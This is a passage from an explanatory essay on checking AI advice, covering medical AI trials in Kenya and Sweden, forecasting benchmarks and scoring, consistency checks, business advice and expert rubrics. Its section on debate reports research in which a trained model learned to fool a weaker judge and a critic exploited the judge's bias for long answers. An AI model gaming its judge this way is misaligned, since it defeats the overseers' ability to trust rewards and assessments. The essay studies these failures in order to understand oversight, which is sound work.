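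The ratings also have weaknesses. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair, at 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it, chose the raters and supplied the model.

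The benefit also depended on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues at resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that could not see the alerts. A clinic that installed the same software without this coaching and feedback might see much less benefit.

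In the randomised trial that followed, 9,691 people saw one of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, and about half of the officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Independent doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

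Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this result is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changes because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, so clinics with sicker patients could distort the raw comparison.

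This result does not show that the tool has no effect. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but that is a large reduction to expect from a tool whose advice clinicians often ignore. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

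Experts who read 2,000 of the trial's records again preferred the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in the AI group. In both studies, the tool passed a check on the quality of the records, but patients' health did not clearly improve. Better records may still improve health over more than 14 days, but neither study shows this.

The trial's abstract also calls AI assistance safe, which is stronger than the evidence allows. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the other, far too few to rule out a rare harm, as the researchers acknowledge later in the paper. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, although the researchers looked for that saving only after the trial.

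### Mammograms and the cancers that screening missed

Breast cancer screening offers a better measure of what an AI system misses, one that doesn't depend on the system's assessment of its own work. The measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram and others grew later, but a screening method that overlooks more tumours should have more of them.

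The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If a tenth of the mammograms scored 10, every 100 mammograms would need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

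The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Screening with AI had also found 29% more cancers, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports no increase in false positives.

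The researchers designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. AI support passed that test, but AusDoc's headline goes further and credits it with a 12% cut in interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI support and 93 without. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 between two such counts, so a gap of 11 is no evidence of a real reduction. The trial does provide good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

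The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Finding a dangerous tumour early can save a life, but some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. Following the women for longer would help show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

### One version in one setting

Unlike a drug, software often changes after its trial. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o with a particular set of instructions, and much stronger models were available by the time its results came out in June 2026. Penda built AI Consult to make switching models easy. A newer model would probably give better advice on average, but it could also make mistakes that GPT-4o did not, and nobody would have tested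 it on patients in a trial.

The results may also differ in other settings. Penda already audited its clinicians and had good electronic records, so AI Consult might help more in a clinic with lower standards. It might help less in a clinic that lacks the tests and drugs it recommends. MASAI compared AI support with two readings of every mammogram, so it does not show how AI support would compare with normal practice in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

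A trial also gives an average, so even if it showed that an AI system's advice on anticoagulants was right for 95% of patients, the 72-year-old could be among the other 5%. Her doctor would have good reason to trust the system, but a checkable answer was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The doctor can still add up her score and confirm her diagnoses. For her risk of bleeding, which those checks don't cover, the system's record in trials is a reasonable guide to how much weight to give its advice.

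Repeating a large trial for every update would take too long, but the method Penda used for its comparison group offers a partial substitute. AI Consult ran unseen during that group's visits and recorded the alerts it would have given. A clinic could run a new model this way alongside the old one and have doctors review the cases where the two disagree. This would reveal many changes in the advice before they reached any patient, but it would miss errors that both models make and could not show how clinicians would respond to the new alerts.

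## Forecasts, strategy and open-ended advice

A company that asks an AI system whether to enter a new market will make that decision only once, so it cannot compare thousands of similar cases as a medical trial can. It also cannot look up the answer in a guideline or confirm it with a proof assistant. But such advice usually depends on forecasts, and anyone can check those against the outcome once it is known.

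### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

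p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever the forecaster states, and the second is smallest when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but says 90% to sound confident should expect a score 0.04 worse.

The Brier score for a single prediction, where lower is better, is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If 80% of a forecaster's 80% predictions come true, those predictions average 0.16, but the one in five that fail score 0.64 each. A fair comparison therefore needs many questions, and their answers must not be in the system's training data. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) points out that older benchmarks used events that had already happened, and that newer models' training data ran past those dates. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, keeps adding questions whose answers are not yet known.

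### AI forecasters and people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Earlier in 2026, the superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute extrapolated that the models would catch up in November. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

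Half of the benchmark's questions are about data series such as share prices, which suit computers well. The other half come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on those questions too, the first time any AI system had done so.

The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to adjust the scores for how hard their questions were compared with the models'. This adjustment becomes less reliable every year. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team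 of all 274 bots did far worse than the best ten, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are weak.

Individual professionals still took the top four places in that contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with a company that makes such agents, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

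These records mostly concern the near future. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, but a company entering a market may need a forecast of its sales in three years. By the time anyone can score that forecast, the company will have spent the money to enter the market, and the system will probably have been replaced.

Skill on one subject may not carry over to another, either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer the top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. One such score could be bad luck, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

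### Finding errors before the event

Some forecasts are wrong regardless of the outcome. If a system gives a company a 60% chance of making a profit next year and a 50% chance of not making one, it has made a mistake, because the two probabilities must sum to 100%. Lowering both by five percentage points would reduce the combined Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the company makes a profit and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks like this for AI systems whose answers nobody can compare with the truth.

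*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how badly a system breaks such rules. One rule applies when an event P can't happen without another event Q. Selling at least 10,000 bicycles, for example, means selling at least 5,000, so the forecast for P, written F(P), must not exceed F(Q). If it does, the size of the violation is

(F(P) − F(Q)) / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(Q)(1 − F(Q)) + β),

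where β is a small constant. Ignoring β, forecasts of 30% for P and 25% for Q give a violation of 0.08, while forecasts of 6% and 1% give 0.19. The gap is five points both times, but it matters more in the second case, where one forecast is six times the other.

Another rule limits the chance that two events both happen. If their separate probabilities are 70% and 60%, the chance of both must lie between 30% and 60%. A user can run all these checks in minutes by asking the system a few related questions.

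However, a system that answered 50% to every question would pass all three checks but be useless. Consistency checks are therefore far from sound, although a violation proves that something is wrong.

### The path not taken

Suppose a company takes an AI's advice to enter a new market and its profits rise by 5%. They might have risen by 8% if it had stayed out, in which case entering was a mistake. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so even complete accounts can't show whether the advice was right.

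Asking for two forecasts, one for each choice, doesn't fully solve this, because only the forecast for the choice the company makes can be scored. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the best human forecasters.

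Accurate conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose demand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the company's profits have a 70% chance of growing if demand is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak, whether or not the company enters the market. Suppose also that the company would enter 80% of the time when demand is strong and 20% of the time when it is weak. The chance of growth is then 62% if the company enters and 38% if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, but entering has no effect on profits. The figures differ because the company is more likely to enter when demand is strong, which is also when profits are more likely to grow.

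The remedy is to compare forecasts for the same level of demand. If demand is strong, both forecasts are 70%. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but not for a computer. The method works only if the list includes every factor that matters, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

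The institute is now testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to see how the outcome differs. The experiment may show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, although real markets are much harder to predict than the game.

### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

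Researchers can measure the effect of advice on real businesses if they have enough businesses to compare. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen half access through WhatsApp to a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and gave the rest a standard business guide.

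The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant average effect on revenues or profits. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of only about 2.5%. A simple comparison of roughly 320 owners who had the adviser with roughly 320 who didn't would probably miss an effect that small.

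The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* concludes that the owner's judgment made the difference. That is plausible, because an owner who can't tell good advice from bad may follow the wrong suggestions. But the researchers randomized only access to the adviser, so other differences between the owners could also explain the result. Struggling owners may have had less money to carry out the better ideas, or less time to recover from a failed one.

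An owner who followed a suggestion to cut prices and then lost money can't tell from these averages whether the suggestion was bad, just as a patient can't tell from a medical trial's averages whether the treatment helped them. The results are also for GPT-4, and newer models may give owners fewer bad suggestions to choose from.

### Dividing a question into parts

An owner making a single decision can still check parts of the advice. Suppose an AI system advises a bicycle maker to spend €2 million on entering Portugal's electric bicycle market. Its answer contains five kinds of statement, and each needs a different check.

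| Kind of statement | Example | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Shops in Portugal sell 50,000 electric bicycles a year | Read the cited source | Whether the source is right and up to date |
| Calculation | With 4% of the market and a profit of €400 per bicycle, the company earns €800,000 a year and recovers its money in two and a half years | Repeat the arithmetic | Whether the 4% and the €400 are realistic |
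| Forecast | The company has a 70% chance of reaching 4% of the market within two years | Look at the system's scores on similar questions, and test related forecasts for consistency | Whether this forecast is good |
| Causal claim | Showrooms would raise sales by a third | Open showrooms in randomly chosen towns and compare sales with other towns | Whether the effect would last or be the same elsewhere |
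| Value judgment | The likely profit is worth the risk of losing €2 million | Ask the owners what loss they could accept | Nothing that outside evidence could settle |

The division shows which statements matter most. If the company wins only 2% of the market, it will take five years to recover its money instead of two and a half. Owners who want their money back within four years need to sell 1,250 bicycles a year, or 2.5% of the market, so they should ask the system for the probability of reaching 2.5%, which the recommendation did not include. The answer must be at least 70%, since a company that reaches 4% has also reached 2.5%.

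It also reveals value judgments that look like calculations. A system that calls the plan profitable because it pays for itself within five years assumes that the owners are willing to wait that long. The arithmetic may be correct, but an owner who plans to retire in three years could reasonably reject the plan.

The recommendation could still be wrong even if every statement in the table passed its check. The system may have left out a better option, such as licensing the design to a Portuguese manufacturer, or failed to mention that a competitor is about to halve its prices. As with the missing tram studies, someone has to look beyond the answer to notice these omissions.

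### Expert rubrics

When many different answers could be good, experts can write a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a good answer should meet. A grader can then mark each requirement as met or not met. The rubric serves as a partial specification for advice.

The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which contains 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and who wrote the criteria for grading the answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the best models had doubled their average scores within a year, but that scores fell by a third when the benchmark measured worst-case performance. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information, though much stronger models have appeared since.

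A total score can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and five each for four other items, such as explaining the possible causes clearly. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 20 points out of 30, while one that says only "Call an ambulance now" scores 10. For someone having a heart attack, the second answer is much better. Rubric writers can prevent this by making some items compulsory, but they have to think of the danger in advance.

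Experts could write a rubric for the bicycle maker too, which might require an answer to name the main competitors, say how the company would pay for the expansion, and state when it should withdraw. A grader can check for these, though the grader is often an AI judge, with the weaknesses such judges have. But an answer can name every competitor and still badly misjudge what they will do. The studies at Penda's clinics also suggest that better marks from experts may not mean better results.

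### Debate before a weaker judge

A rubric lists only the faults its writers expected. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, an opponent looks for faults in the particular answer. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them, which can be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Debate is related to prover–verifier games, but the judge hears from both sides. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

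Early experiments were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer, with the story in front of them. Quotations from the story helped them, but adding the arguments didn't help any further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes, with a similar result.

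Two years later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judges see the stories. Two AI debaters could read them, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

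More recent experiments moved on to questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with different views on COVID-19 to judge claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about little-known developments in science and technology. The table shows the share of correct answers when judges chose between two options, so guessing would give about 50%.

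| Experiment | Judges | Without debate or adviser | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People who could see the story and quotations | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Khan and colleagues | People who could not see the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models that could not see the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream or sceptical views | 61.4% before the adviser, 63.2% before the debate | 60.0% | 70.1% |
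| Carro and colleagues | People without expertise in the subject | 51.3% before the adviser, 41.3% before the debate | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The first two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Khan and colleagues' judges started with almost no information, so any genuine quotation could help them. Even the single adviser raised people's accuracy by 18 points. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the quotations and could look at the story. Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent a different story that the judge couldn't disprove. A business debate would also need evidence that can be checked, such as links to sales figures that the owner can open.

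The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it was wrong half the time. If a real system is right 90% of the time, a user who simply follows it will do better than any group in the table. Debate is more useful when the user has reason to doubt the adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued for the wrong one.

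The final nine-point gap in Carro and colleagues' study could easily be due to chance, since the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged a debate and 80 had an adviser. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started with unusually low scores. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65%, whereas letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help.

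AI judges benefited less reliably. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though not by a statistically significant amount. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In that study, a strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points.

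In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge checked the solution much less often after a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable. If this holds for business advice, an owner could ask a second system for its best objection to the plan, check that objection, and skip further debate.

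Developers can also use debate in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

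The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests it won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting its criticism to 150 words or fewer, but that left less room to explain complicated faults. They could see what was going wrong because they knew the correct answers. Nobody would have such answers when training on business advice, so a critic that won unfairly would be much harder to detect.

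### Whether partial checks create false authority

If the bicycle maker's owners confirm every fact and calculation in the recommendation, they may also trust its forecast, which nobody has checked. A partial check could then mislead them into treating a guess as a finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that people are more likely to defer too much to an AI system if they believe it knows more than they do, and a page of correct figures could easily create that belief.

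Only indirect evidence suggests that confirming one part of an answer makes people accept a bad forecast in another part. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations raised people's trust in ChatGPT's answers, although few people looked at the citations. Two of Elasky and colleagues' AI judges checked less after hearing from a critic. Neither study tested the effect itself. Researchers could do so by giving participants recommendations with correct facts and poor forecasts, and telling only half of the participants that somebody had checked the facts.

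A recommendation that passes a check of its facts and arithmetic deserves some extra trust, because a system that recommends carelessly is also more likely to get its facts wrong. Suppose that 60% of a system's recommendations are good, and that 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones pass the check. A recommendation that passes then has a 64% chance of being good. The bad ones pass so often because most of them fail in their forecasts or causal claims, which the check doesn't cover. An owner who becomes 90% confident after the check has misunderstood what it covered.

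Partial checks are useful because they reduce what the owners must take on trust. With only the recommendation "Enter the Portuguese market", the owners would have to trust the whole analysis. After the checks, they mainly have to decide whether the company can win 2.5% of the market and whether they could bear the loss if it doesn't. They can ask someone who has sold bicycles in Portugal about the market share, and that person doesn't need to review the other figures.

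Partial checks can also rule out bad advice. If Portuguese shops sell 5,000 electric bicycles a year instead of 50,000, a 4% share would bring in €80,000 a year, and the company would need 25 years to recover its money. The owners can reject that recommendation without judging the forecast. For advice that passes, the danger of false authority depends largely on how the system presents the result. Labelling the whole report "verified" encourages readers to assume that the 70% was checked too. Marking that figure as unchecked would make this mistake less likely.
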